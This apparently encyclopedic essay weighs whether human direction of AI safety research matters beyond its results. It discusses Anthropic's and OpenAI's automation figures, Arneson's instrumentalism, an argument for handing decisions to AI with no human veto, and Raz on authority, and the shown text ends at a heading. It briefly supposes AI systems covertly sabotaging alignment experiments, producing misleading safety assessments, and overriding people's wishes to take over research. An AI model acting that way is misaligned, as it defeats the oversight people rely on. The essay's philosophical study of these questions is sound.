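# Whether human direction of AI safety research has value beyond its results

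## What directing AI safety research means, and who does it now

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its largest branch, alignment research, tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Universities, non-profit groups and government institutes do safety research, but much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Since 2025 these companies have handed much of their research work to AI agents, which are models that write and run code and can work for hours on one task.

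People still choose most of the questions in AI safety research. Whether they should keep doing so, even if AI systems became better at it, is a question of ethics and political philosophy as much as engineering. Those who think something would be lost if AI systems took over the choice appeal to legitimacy (the right to make such choices), accountability (the duty to answer for them), understanding (a grasp of the reasons behind the findings), or autonomy (people's interest in steering their own future). Their opponents hold that only outcomes matter.

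### Two projects

Can a weaker AI model reliably supervise a stronger one? The question matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can test that directly yet, so researchers let a weak model play the part of the human supervisor. In April 2026 Anthropic published an attempt at the problem, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June of that year, summarises. The project had a floor, the score the weak supervisor gets on its own, and a ceiling, the score the strong model gets after training on correct answers. What counts is the share of the gap that a method of supervision recovers:

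share recovered = (strong model's score under weak supervision − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80. Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23% of the gap, which would be a score of 64.6. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% of the gap, or 79.4 on the same scale, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing.

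In a second, quite different project, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, spent about eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 estimating how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of any speed-up came from AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the researchers read internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. This is safety research because, as the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish put it, the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks grow. METR estimated that progress on the company's own index of tests had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8); Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives more detail. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration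 to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and so may exaggerate the real improvement.

The supervision project started with a score to maximise, but METR did not, and deciding what "faster" should mean was a large part of its work.

### Direction and execution

Directing research means deciding which questions to study, how to frame them, which results to trust and when to stop. The rest of the work is execution. The supervision project includes examples of both.

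People at Anthropic chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which expressed a vague worry about supervision as a gap between two numbers. Whoever writes the rubric decides which version of that worry the research addresses. This rubric rewards recovered accuracy and gives no obvious credit for catching a strong model that hides what it can do.

The agents then proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again. Anthropic reports that the agents designed every experiment and that people's only meaningful role was setting the direction.

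Someone still had to judge what the 97% result meant. It did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic puts into production, which could mean that the method needs repair, that the test was too easy, or that the whole approach is a dead end and the money should go elsewhere. Running the same experiment again would not show which explanation is right. Anthropic calls the skill needed to decide "research taste", which it says includes choosing the problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end.

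The boundary is not sharp, though. An agent that designs an experiment is directing research on a small scale, because it chooses what to try next. Anthropic describes a ladder that its employees climb. A newcomer fixes a broken export button, a more experienced engineer finds out why a network slows under load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. AI systems could take over the lower rungs and leave the top one to people, and the dispute about human direction is mostly about that top rung.

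Direction also takes very little time. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) reported that forming hypotheses is quick and implementing them is slow, but that both are crucial. A laboratory can therefore use AI for nearly all of its working hours while people still direct the research. Direction could instead pass to AI with hardly any change in the hours that people work, which would be harder to notice.

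### Who sets the direction now

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Research acceleration* that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were contributing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour.

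OpenAI offered two pieces of evidence about who directs research. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. The second finding is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and a decision to switch lines of research fits in a sentence. Agents could produce few planning tokens and still strongly influence priorities, for instance by drafting the list of options from which people choose. Nothing OpenAI published indicates that this happens, but its measure could not detect it.

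OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it would work under human supervision. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the target as a system that could set its own research questions, which would fully hand over direction to the AI. In an essay that Kahn quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the hard part of automating research is doing it so that people still have a share in improving the systems afterwards.

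Anthropic has put a number on the change. Its R&D Automation Index (R&D is research and development) uses a scale that the research group Epoch AI proposed in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026):

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy, for lookups or polishing a text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
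| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, where a system would itself identify the problem, work out a solution, and build, test and deploy it.

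Claude "leads" at level 4, but a person still makes the request and approves the result. Having a quarter of the work at level 4 means that people have handed over a quarter of the execution, including the small choices within it, not that Claude picks a quarter of the questions.

There are also reasons to treat the figure with caution. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from the work logs, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree whose most detailed tier has 378 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Claude models therefore rated how much of Anthropic's work Claude leads, which could push the figure up or down, and nobody outside the company has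 published a check. Epoch AI calls ratings on its scale "quite subjective".

Besides, the index covers AI development as a whole. Mint reports that in one sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI R&D, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so these shares are a poor guide to total effort. Still, the 26% mainly describes building AI, and the figure for safety research alone could be well above or below it.

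Figures from later in the autumn are consistent with this. In a stock-market filing covered by Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic said that Claude's share of contributions to its code was more than 90% in September, compared with more than 80% in May, and that engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that, in Anthropic's study of its own workforce, agents in its research organisations worked 19 hours in August for every human hour. More relevant to direction, the same study found that agents across the company spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give an instruction, a decision or an approval, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

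METR, which is outside Anthropic but relied on data the company supplied, found in November that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though the researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic says humans have the advantage in research taste "for now", and early measurements suggest that its models are catching up.

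People direct AI safety research, at least at the highest level, and the companies expect to have to decide within a few years whether to hand that role to AI.

### Three readings of "beyond its results"

The claim that human direction has value beyond its results can mean three different things, and people who defend it often switch between them.

On the narrowest reading, "results" means the findings. Human direction would then have value beyond its results if it had any other good consequences, such as staff keeping their skills, the public trusting the laboratory, or someone noticing when a method stops working.

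A stronger claim is that human direction has value beyond all of its consequences, for everyone and over any length of time. The usual example is a right. If the people whom a decision endangers have a right to take part in it, then excluding them wrongs them, even when the decision is exactly the one they would have made and nobody is worse off.

The third reading places the value in the activity. Working out what is worth knowing, then trying to learn it, may be good for a person or a community to do, just as playing music is good apart from the recording. This is narrower than the claim about rights, since people can have a right to decide without finding it rewarding, or the reverse. One Anthropic employee, quoted anonymously by the company, described days when everything works well and "nothing I do matters". If the problem is that the employee feels bad, it is a consequence, and better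 morale would fix it. On the activity reading, even a colleague who felt fine would be missing something.

Accountability and understanding show why it matters whether "results" means only research findings or all consequences. When somebody has to answer for a choice of research, others can question, correct or replace that person, which may improve later choices. Somebody who understands why a safety method works can tell when circumstances have changed enough to break it. Both benefits go beyond the findings, but they are still consequences, so accountability and understanding may have no value beyond results if "results" covers all consequences. They may have some further value, but a defender of that view has to argue for it.

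Philosophers say that a thing has instrumental value because of what it brings about, as money does, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake, as many people think friendship is. Friendship can have both, since friends are also useful. Instrumentalism is the view that a way of making decisions is justified only by the quality of its outcomes. On this view, human direction of AI safety research can have instrumental value but not final value.

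In practice, people give different kinds of reasons together. Tokenfeed's *OpenAI discovers humans are in fact worth keeping around*, a mocking second-hand account, quotes Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that complete automation "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous". Danger is an instrumental reason. "Unfulfilling" could be a complaint about how people would feel or a claim about final value, and the two would need quite different defences.

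### Two laboratories

A thought experiment helps separate such reasons. People set the direction of research in Laboratory P, and an AI system sets it in Laboratory A. Both laboratories use the same agents to run experiments. They take up the problem of weak supervision in the same month, reach the same 97%, discover the same failure to transfer and abandon the approach on the same day. Their findings and safety records are identical, with no escaped agents and no harmful systems released. Does P have anything that A lacks?

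We can call this the equal-results comparison. Like a controlled experiment, it changes one factor, who directs the research, and holds the rest fixed. It excludes the argument that people should direct because they ask better questions, which may well be true, since here the questions and answers are the same. It also excludes the fear that an AI director might covertly sabotage the experiments, because it holds safety equal. An argument from the right to decide still applies, if it was good to begin with.

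P and A can have the same safety record without being equally safe. Suppose a flaw in a method they share comes to light next year. P's staff repair it because they remember why they adopted the method, while A's staff have no idea where to start. The two laboratories were then unequal even before the flaw was found. A fair comparison has to match their prospects as well as their histories, for example by stipulating that A's system would find and repair the flaw just as fast. Testing the stronger claim, that human direction has value beyond all its consequences, also requires matching everything else that follows from it, including skills, morale and public trust.

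Passing the test shows what kind of value someone is claiming, but doesn't prove that the value is real. The reader's gut reaction to the two laboratories is also weak evidence, because it is hard to believe a stipulation. Someone who feels that A lacks something may not have accepted that A is safe.

A more serious limit is that nobody could confirm that two actual laboratories had produced equal results. Different directors would choose different questions, and no record would show what the neglected questions would have revealed. A clean safety history is also poor evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Test scores can mislead too, as in the supervision project, where 97% on the test did not mean 97% on the models that matter. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, an essay on how to track these changes, raises the possibility that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments without anyone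 knowing, in which case the findings would look the same but be wrong.

Outsiders are in an even worse position. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions as necessary to protect commercial secrets and avoid showing competitors how to go faster, but he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

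This uncertainty is a reason, possibly a very strong one, to keep people in charge. But it is an instrumental reason, so it would weaken as methods of checking improved, and it does not support the idea that human direction is worth having for its own sake.

### Whose direction?

"Human direction" also does not specify which humans. The value of autonomy here is self-direction, which means that people direct the research that affects their own future. The "self" may be an individual researcher, a laboratory, a public or humanity as a whole.

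If an AI system, instead of a person at Anthropic, had picked the problem of weak supervision, the researcher who would have picked it would have lost a piece of skilled and possibly satisfying work. Younger colleagues might also have lost a way to advance to such work, since people reach it through junior jobs. Financial Express reports that the share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%. The laboratory would have lost some control over its own programme, though its managers could presumably have taken it back. The public would have lost nothing, because it had no part in the choice. The effect on humanity would have been very small, but it would be larger if every laboratory let AI systems pick every problem and nobody could reverse it.

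In OpenAI's statement, the "people" who set research priorities are people at OpenAI. The same document opens by declaring that advanced AI must be "democratically governed" and that people everywhere need a meaningful voice in its development. Keeping research under the control of OpenAI's staff does nothing to meet either demand. Automation may even widen the gap between those who direct the research and everyone else. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that if companies need fewer researchers, small groups inside them could make large advances with fewer internal or external checks.

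An argument for letting one group direct safety research may not support letting another do so. If exercising judgment is good for the person who does it, that is a reason for researchers to direct the work, but giving the public a vote would not provide that benefit. The public has a stronger case if people are entitled to a say in risks that others impose on them, and researchers' fulfilment would not satisfy that claim. Humanity's interest in keeping control of its future may not depend much on which people make the decisions, but no institution lets humanity decide as a whole, so a smaller group always has to act for it. The premise that people should decide therefore doesn't show that the current staff of a few companies should go on deciding.

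## The argument that only outcomes count

Instrumentalists think that AI safety research should go to whoever would direct it best, whether that is a company's staff, a public body or an AI system. Their argument can run as follows:

1. Safety research exists to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.
2. The people who would suffer that harm have the strongest claim on how the research goes.
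3. What they can claim is protection, so whoever would prevent the most harm should direct the research.
4. At some point, an AI system will prevent more harm as director than any person or group would.
5. From then on, the AI system should direct the research.

The fourth line is a prediction and may be false, but if it comes true, the appeal to likely victims is hard to resist. Enjoying the work looks like a poor excuse for a researcher who insists on choosing her own problems when she knows that an AI system would choose better ones and that people will die because of the difference.

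The argument's weak point is the word "strongest", because people's strongest claim may not be their only one. Patients' claim to good treatment is stronger than nurses' claim to decent hours, but the nurses' claim still decides between two rotas that would heal the same number of patients. Laboratories P and A are equally safe and differ only in that people direct P and an AI system directs A. The claim to protection therefore gives no reason to prefer either, but a weaker claim could still be a reason to prefer P. Someone can accept that a safer AI director should take over and also believe that something less important would be lost. To show that nothing would be lost, an instrumentalist has to argue that protection is the only thing people can claim.

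The argument that only outcomes count rests on a bold premise, because the purpose of an activity doesn't settle everything people owe one another while they pursue it. Clinical trials, for example, exist to find treatments, yet doctors may not enrol patients without their consent, even if doing so would find a treatment sooner.

### Arneson on the right to power

Most philosophical debate over whether only outcomes count has concerned democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between evaluating democracy by its outcomes, compared with those of other methods, and evaluating it by qualities inherent in the method. The American philosopher Richard Arneson accepts only evaluation by outcomes.

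Arneson (2004), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, starts from a line in Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, "things belong to people who are good for them". In the play the thing is land, which an owner wastes by keeping out someone who would farm it more productively. Arneson applies the principle to government, arguing that a person has a moral right to political power only to the extent that granting the right produces the best consequences overall. He thinks birth no more entitles citizens to an equal say than it entitles aristocrats to rule.

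He still supports democracy. In *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy* (2003), he holds that democracy is legitimate, when it is, because its operation over time produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. This criterion applies to an arrangement's results over time, so an AI system that outdoes people on one project hasn't met it. Whether democracy meets the criterion can also change when a new feasible alternative appears. If citizens hold power only because nobody has found anything better, a better option would end their claim to it, and the criterion doesn't limit the options to human ones.

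In one respect, the thesis applies easily to research. Philosophers ask what entitles governments to rule because governments force people to obey, but a research director who picks one problem over another forces nobody outside the laboratory to do anything. Universities and companies try to fill such posts by ability, and hardly anyone believes in a birthright to choose experiments. Someone can therefore reject instrumentalism about democracy and still accept it about laboratories.

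But the findings of safety research inform decisions about whether to release an AI system, and a wrong decision endangers people who had no part in it. The more choosing a research question resembles deciding to impose risk, the more it resembles exercising political power. Objections to rule by experts then become relevant, such as the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing best doesn't by itself give anyone authority over others.

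Brecht's farmers can weigh a harvest, but a director of safety research also has to decide which harms to look for and how to trade a small chance of catastrophe against a lesser harm that is almost certain. Nobody can pick the director by results until somebody has chosen how to measure them, and that choice is itself part of directing the research. An instrumentalist can answer that some measures are better than others and that whoever is best at finding them should choose. That may be right, but comparing scores won't show who is best at finding them.

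### A case for handoff

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. Bentham's Bulldog is the pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, an ethics blogger who wrote the essay in June as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation focused on the transition to advanced AI. The essay is about high-stakes decisions in general, such as how to govern or how to share out the resources of space. Adelstein does not argue specifically for handing over safety research, so his argument needs some adapting to apply here.

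He gives three reasons for handoff. AI systems could be more virtuous than people, because developers build them with moral aims in mind, whereas no such aims guided human evolution. He considers today's models already friendlier and more reflective than people. AI systems could also be far more intelligent, and a world with superintelligence will pose problems that people may be unable to solve. They could also be faster, and some threats may require a response before any human could choose one.

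He also wants these systems to revise their values in response to moral argument, because he thinks people today are probably making grave moral mistakes, as earlier societies did. He guesses that a world run on a sensible compromise among moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world. If people stay in charge, he expects a world that nobody steers by any moral view. He guesses that this world would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the value of the best possible world. He leaves much of the support for these figures to later essays. A reader who thought instead that human control might achieve half of the possible value would have far less reason to accept the risks of handoff.

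Speed is the reason that applies best to safety research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that AI will massively accelerate the development of more capable systems while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans, who won't have enough time. Intelligence applies to the extent that AI systems acquire research taste. Virtue matters more when a director decides whose safety the research should serve than when the director chooses between two experiments. The case for moral reflection applies least. Almost every moral view condemns an AI catastrophe, so a director can work on preventing one without first settling, say, whether it is good to create extra happy people.

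Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only to systems that meet six conditions:

- **Alignment:** There is strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, either from good behaviour in important situations where they could misbehave or from inspection of their inner workings.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** They want to find moral truths and are good at it, which professional philosophers could help to judge.
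- **No lock-in:** They remain willing to change their values.
- **Coherence:** Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons. He says that current models fail this condition.
- **Intelligence:** They are capable enough for the decisions in question, and vastly superior to people before they take most decisions.
- **Testing:** They have made good low-stakes decisions, for instance in running a company. A period follows in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

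After that he does not want people to keep a veto. A novice who could overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would make Carlsen's play worse. He also expects people to block the advice they most need, since the moral errors people have yet to correct tend to be the ones they least want to correct. The analogy assumes that Carlsen is trying to win. A veto would look more sensible if he might be playing for the other side, and much of what people are trying to measure in safety research is the chance that an AI is working against them.

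### Would handoff wrong anyone?

One objection to handoff is that it would take away people's say over their own future. Bentham's Bulldog replies that keeping power in human hands would exclude far more beings if digital minds, which would exist on computers, deserve political rights. He expects nearly all future conscious beings to be digital minds. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many of them as humans, though he warns against taking the number too literally, and concludes that handoff would in expectation benefit at least billions of beings for every person who lost a say.

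This reply doesn't support instrumentalism, the view that only outcomes count. If excluding digital minds wrongs them whatever the results, then having a say matters for more than its results, which instrumentalists deny. If exclusion is bad only because people would neglect digital minds, a human government that looked after them would do just as well. The reply can still challenge opponents who value political equality for its own sake.

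Digital minds would also have an unusual stake in safety research, because much of it concerns how to monitor, restrain and retrain AI systems. If such systems have interests, this stake is a reason to take those interests into account. It would also give an AI director a conflict of interest of the kind that leads human judges to step aside, because the director would be deciding how tightly to restrain systems like itself.

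A reader commenting on the essay at Forethought objects that states and companies can rewrite an AI system in a way nobody can rewrite a person, so giving power to digital minds might just give it to whoever controls them. The author answers that systems a corporation controls presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and he supports handing power only to virtuous ones. The reader replies that a company could build virtuous systems to encourage the handoff and then seize control of them. The same could happen in Laboratory A, where whoever retrained the AI director could redirect the research without appearing to direct it.

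Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. This might work for dividing up resources, but it doesn't help with safety research, since a dangerous AI system could threaten people far from the laboratory that built it.

In his closest analogy to research, he says nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say before experts decide which treatments to develop. He adds that children can't vote and that citizens already leave most decisions to elected representatives. He finds it plausible that democratic participation has only instrumental value.

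The cancer analogy fits because choosing which treatments to develop is a way of directing research. If an AI system chose them and just as many patients recovered, many people would probably feel that the public had lost little. But patients can refuse a treatment, while nobody can opt out of the risk from a badly tested AI system. The public also influences medical research indirectly, through the governments that fund and regulate it. And the analogy compares experts with people who know nothing. It supports keeping amateurs from choosing experiments, but it supports human experts handing that choice to AI systems only if the systems are better at it.

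Bentham's Bulldog's other comparisons support his case less, because children grow up and get the vote, and citizens can dismiss a representative at the next election. He accepts that early handoff should ideally be reversible, through a legal process that lets people take power back. But he also requires the systems to be vastly more intelligent than people, and it is hard to see how such a process would work against them unless they cooperated.

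### Explaining the feeling away

People who accept that Laboratories P and A have identical results may still feel that A has lost something. Instrumentalists can try to debunk the feeling, that is, to explain it in a way that removes its value as evidence:

1. People came to value directing their own affairs because doing so usually got them better results. They knew their own circumstances, and those who offered to decide for them often had other interests.
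2. A feeling with this origin would persist even where self-direction brought no better results, because an ingrained habit doesn't stop when somebody removes the usual reason for it.
3. People would therefore have the feeling whether or not self-direction had final value, so the feeling is no evidence that it does.

A fear of snakes works in much the same way. It protected people from bites, and people can still feel it when a snake is behind glass, but their fear doesn't make that snake dangerous.

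The same reasoning could debunk far too much. Animals probably evolved to dislike pain because it usually signals injury, but people also dislike pain that signals no injury, such as a migraine. The reasoning would imply that their conviction that a migraine is bad is no evidence that it is bad. Few instrumentalists would accept that. They also can't give up all such convictions, because safety research has no harm to prevent unless some things are bad in themselves.

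An instrumentalist might answer that pain is a special case, since anyone who has a migraine knows directly that it is bad. But this answer does not protect other values from being debunked by their origins. Arneson calls himself an egalitarian, and concern for equality presumably has a history too, perhaps in the habits that helped small groups cooperate. Someone who keeps equality and debunks self-direction has to explain why origins discredit only self-direction.

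The claim about origins is also a conjecture. If people valued self-direction only for its results, they should give it up fairly readily wherever something else had a better record. They let a satnav choose their route, but few would let a matchmaking program choose their spouse, however good its record, and it isn't obvious that results explain the difference. An instrumentalist could say that a bad marriage does more harm than a wrong turn, so people are right to be more careful about it. But people might also value directing some parts of their lives for its own sake. If they do, it matters whether directing safety research is more like choosing a route or choosing a spouse.

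The argument has some force. The feeling that A lacks something doesn't by itself establish final value, and anyone who believes in that value needs to say what makes human direction worth having. But this doesn't show that human direction has no final value.

### Benevolent dictators

Instrumentalism permits benevolent dictatorship, which many people consider reason enough to reject the view. Under Arneson's principle, a dictator who governed better over time than any feasible alternative would have a right to rule, and citizens would have no grounds to complain about being excluded.

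Instrumentalists usually reply that no benevolent dictator exists. Absolute rulers tend to become cruel, or they die and leave their power to somebody worse, and their subjects can't remove them peacefully. But most of these are facts about human rulers that might not hold for AI systems. Instrumentalists who hope for a wise and incorruptible AI director can't also dismiss the benevolent dictator as unrealistic.

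Readers of the handoff essay at Forethought disagree about how bad such rule would be. One thinks that under "a benevolent Emperor Claudius", people could have more control over their own lives than they do today, even if they had no control over society's biggest decisions. Another quotes the ancient Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi on a marsh pheasant that walks ten steps for each peck of food but would rather not live in a cage, even if its keeper treated it like a king. The pheasant is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because a cage takes away both kinds of control.

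The objection is less serious for a single laboratory. Scientists often work under directors they didn't elect, and this rarely looks like tyranny, partly because they can leave and other laboratories can study what the director neglects. The objection becomes more serious if copies of one AI model direct safety research everywhere.

High stakes also weaken the case for human direction. Many philosophers who value democracy for its own sake accept that courts may overrule a majority to prevent severe injustice. They might accept an AI director for similar reasons if it made a catastrophe much less likely. They could still regard the public's reduced influence as a loss, whereas a strict instrumentalist would not. How much extra risk, if any, would be worth accepting to avoid that loss is a separate question.

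### What counts as an outcome

Instrumentalists might try to accommodate the objection by counting self-direction as part of the outcome. One result of Laboratory P's work is a world in which people directed the research. If this makes the outcome better, instrumentalists can agree with everyone who prefers P while still counting only outcomes.

"Consequentializing" means taking whatever matters in a rival moral theory and building it into the ranking of outcomes. A rule against breaking promises, for example, becomes the claim that outcomes containing broken promises are worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the complaints that theories constructed this way are gimmicky and that they explain too little. Both complaints apply here. If someone values human direction for its own sake, rewriting that value as a feature of the outcome doesn't explain why it matters. And if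 any consideration can count as an outcome, the claim that only outcomes count no longer rules anything out.

Instrumentalists need a narrower definition of "outcome" to make a claim that others could deny. They might count only what could be described without mentioning who made the decisions, such as deaths, illness, knowledge and satisfaction. This excludes the mere fact that people decided, and instrumentalists have to defend that exclusion.

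The wider definition isn't always empty, either. Suppose an AI system took over safety research for ten years against everyone's wishes, because this would let later generations direct far more of it. The takeover could be justified if self-direction is a good to increase, like health, but if people have a right to it, the gain to later generations may not excuse overriding the people alive now. The two views therefore differ unless the ranking of outcomes gives special weight to overriding the people alive now, which amounts to accepting that they have the right.

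### Alignment before handoff

Bentham's Bulldog says people shouldn't hand over control to AI until they are sure they have solved alignment, "or unless the alternative is worse". This is a reasonable precaution for handing over a government, but it is circular for alignment research, because that research is how people would find out whether they had solved alignment. If they can't hand over the research until they know, they have to direct it until the most important part is done.

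As a partial solution, Carlsmith proposes aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and he thinks it is probably much easier. People would therefore need assurance only about a system of that ability in that job, and the system could help with the rest.

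However, he distinguishes using such a system from handing over to it, which he defines as people no longer playing any meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Without a handover, AI systems could do the research while people evaluated it as it arrived and intervened when they found a problem. People would still direct the research in part, by deciding which results to trust and when to stop.

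Under this approach, choosing the questions may be the last task that people could safely hand over to AI. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating AI's work where there is a number to improve, an experiment to run or a proof to check. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, where people mostly have to judge the work by thinking about it. Deciding which safety problems matter seems largely conceptual, so an AI system could produce excellent experiments for a long time before anyone had good evidence about how well it chooses problems.

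This can go wrong even if the system isn't hostile. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments without intending to sabotage the work, because alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. A laboratory that relied on those assessments could conclude that its systems had met the alignment condition when they hadn't. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* tries to answer a related worry of the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, which it sums up as "garbage-in, garbage-out". The worry is that people want AI's help with work they don't know how to do, so a system that learns from them may repeat their mistakes.

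Skill at building AI is not good evidence of skill at making it safe. OpenAI disclosed that its model Astra consistently does worse on safety and alignment tasks than on tasks that advance AI capabilities, as Alexa Pan discussed on the Redwood Research blog in November 2026. This is one company's observation of one model, but it is a reason not to use figures for AI development in general to measure readiness to direct safety research.

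The condition of philosophical aptitude is also hard to test. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the sequel to the handoff essay, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, though he thinks AI could still become good at answering them. Research taste is easier to check, because some questions visibly prove fruitful within a few years. But this check is less useful for decisions about rare catastrophes, which matter most in safety research.

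He replies to doubters that he claims only that people should hand over alignment research if they have the necessary guarantees. That is a fair defence of the principle, because the circularity affects only the point at which people could hand it over.

The exception for cases where "the alternative is worse" could lead to an earlier handover. A laboratory that expected people to be too slow might let an AI direct its safety research without the guarantees because it thought waiting was riskier. Its staff would have to compare the danger of a poorly understood AI director with the danger of delay, using the same unfinished research to estimate both.

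## When to defer to a better judge, and whether AI is one

Instrumentalists want safety research directed by whoever would do it best. Even if that were an AI system, the people in a laboratory would need a reason to follow its choices when their own judgment differed. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, describes this as the problem of how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's.

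His answer, set out in the 1980s and revised in that 2006 article, is that authority is a service. A person should follow a directive if she would conform better to the reasons she already has by following it than by acting on her own assessment. The directive should rest on those same reasons, and it replaces her own weighing of them. In one of Raz's examples, two people who can't settle a dispute ask an arbitrator to decide it. The arbitrator ought to consider the facts they were arguing about. Once she has ruled, they shouldn't weigh her ruling alongside those facts, because the ruling already reflects them, so weighing both would count the facts twice.

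A safety researcher already has a reason to work on whatever would prevent the most harm. On Raz's account, if she would do that more reliably by taking the projects an AI system picks for her, she should take them, including the ones she would have turned down.

Authority of this kind covers some people and questions but not others. Raz points out that a government may have authority over most people about which medicines are safe, but none over an expert pharmacologist, who would do better to rely on her own knowledge. An AI system could likewise have authority over a newcomer before it had any over a senior colleague, and over the design of an experiment long before it had any over a laboratory's priorities.

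Obedience alone doesn't establish authority in Raz's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a state a de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them think it has genuine authority. An AI planning tool could become a de facto authority in a laboratory just because everyone assumed it knew best.

In *The Service Conception*, Kirby asks whether Raz's account also needs to require that people reliably believe the authority meets the other conditions. Without this requirement, an AI system could have authority over researchers who had no way to discover that it was the better judge. Adding it would make the system's authority depend on how good their evidence was.

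### When deciding for oneself counts for more

Raz adds an independence condition. He thinks that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly, and that on those matters even a better judge has no authority over them. Choosing friends is plausibly one such matter. Someone who let an adviser choose her friends might end up with more suitable ones and still have had more reason to choose them herself.

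At first sight, safety research isn't a matter in which people should choose for themselves even when someone else would choose better. People who choose their friends badly mostly harm themselves, whereas a researcher who picks the wrong project may leave strangers exposed to a preventable danger. Nobody thinks a surgeon may perform the worse of two operations just so that the choice is her own.

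But setting a research agenda also means deciding which harms to look for and how much risk to accept. A laboratory might have to choose between studying how an AI system could escape human control and studying how chatbots encourage emotional dependence. The choice depends partly on how likely each harm is, which a better judge could help estimate, and partly on how much each would matter. People may have reason to judge the importance of each harm for themselves, even if they do it badly. The independence condition therefore seems to give people a much stronger reason to decide for themselves which risks are acceptable than to choose for themselves between two ways of training a model.

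The two are hard to separate in practice, as the scoring rubric for the weak-supervision project showed. And if people should decide these matters for themselves, the researchers can't be the only ones deciding, because the risks fall on everyone.

The condition is also relevant to Laboratory P, directed by humans, and Laboratory A, directed by AI, which get the same results. If deciding for oneself can matter more than getting a better decision, it must also have some value when the decisions are equally good. Anyone who accepts the condition for some part of safety research therefore has a reason to prefer P, but they still have to explain why deciding for oneself matters in that part.

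### Replacing one's own reasons

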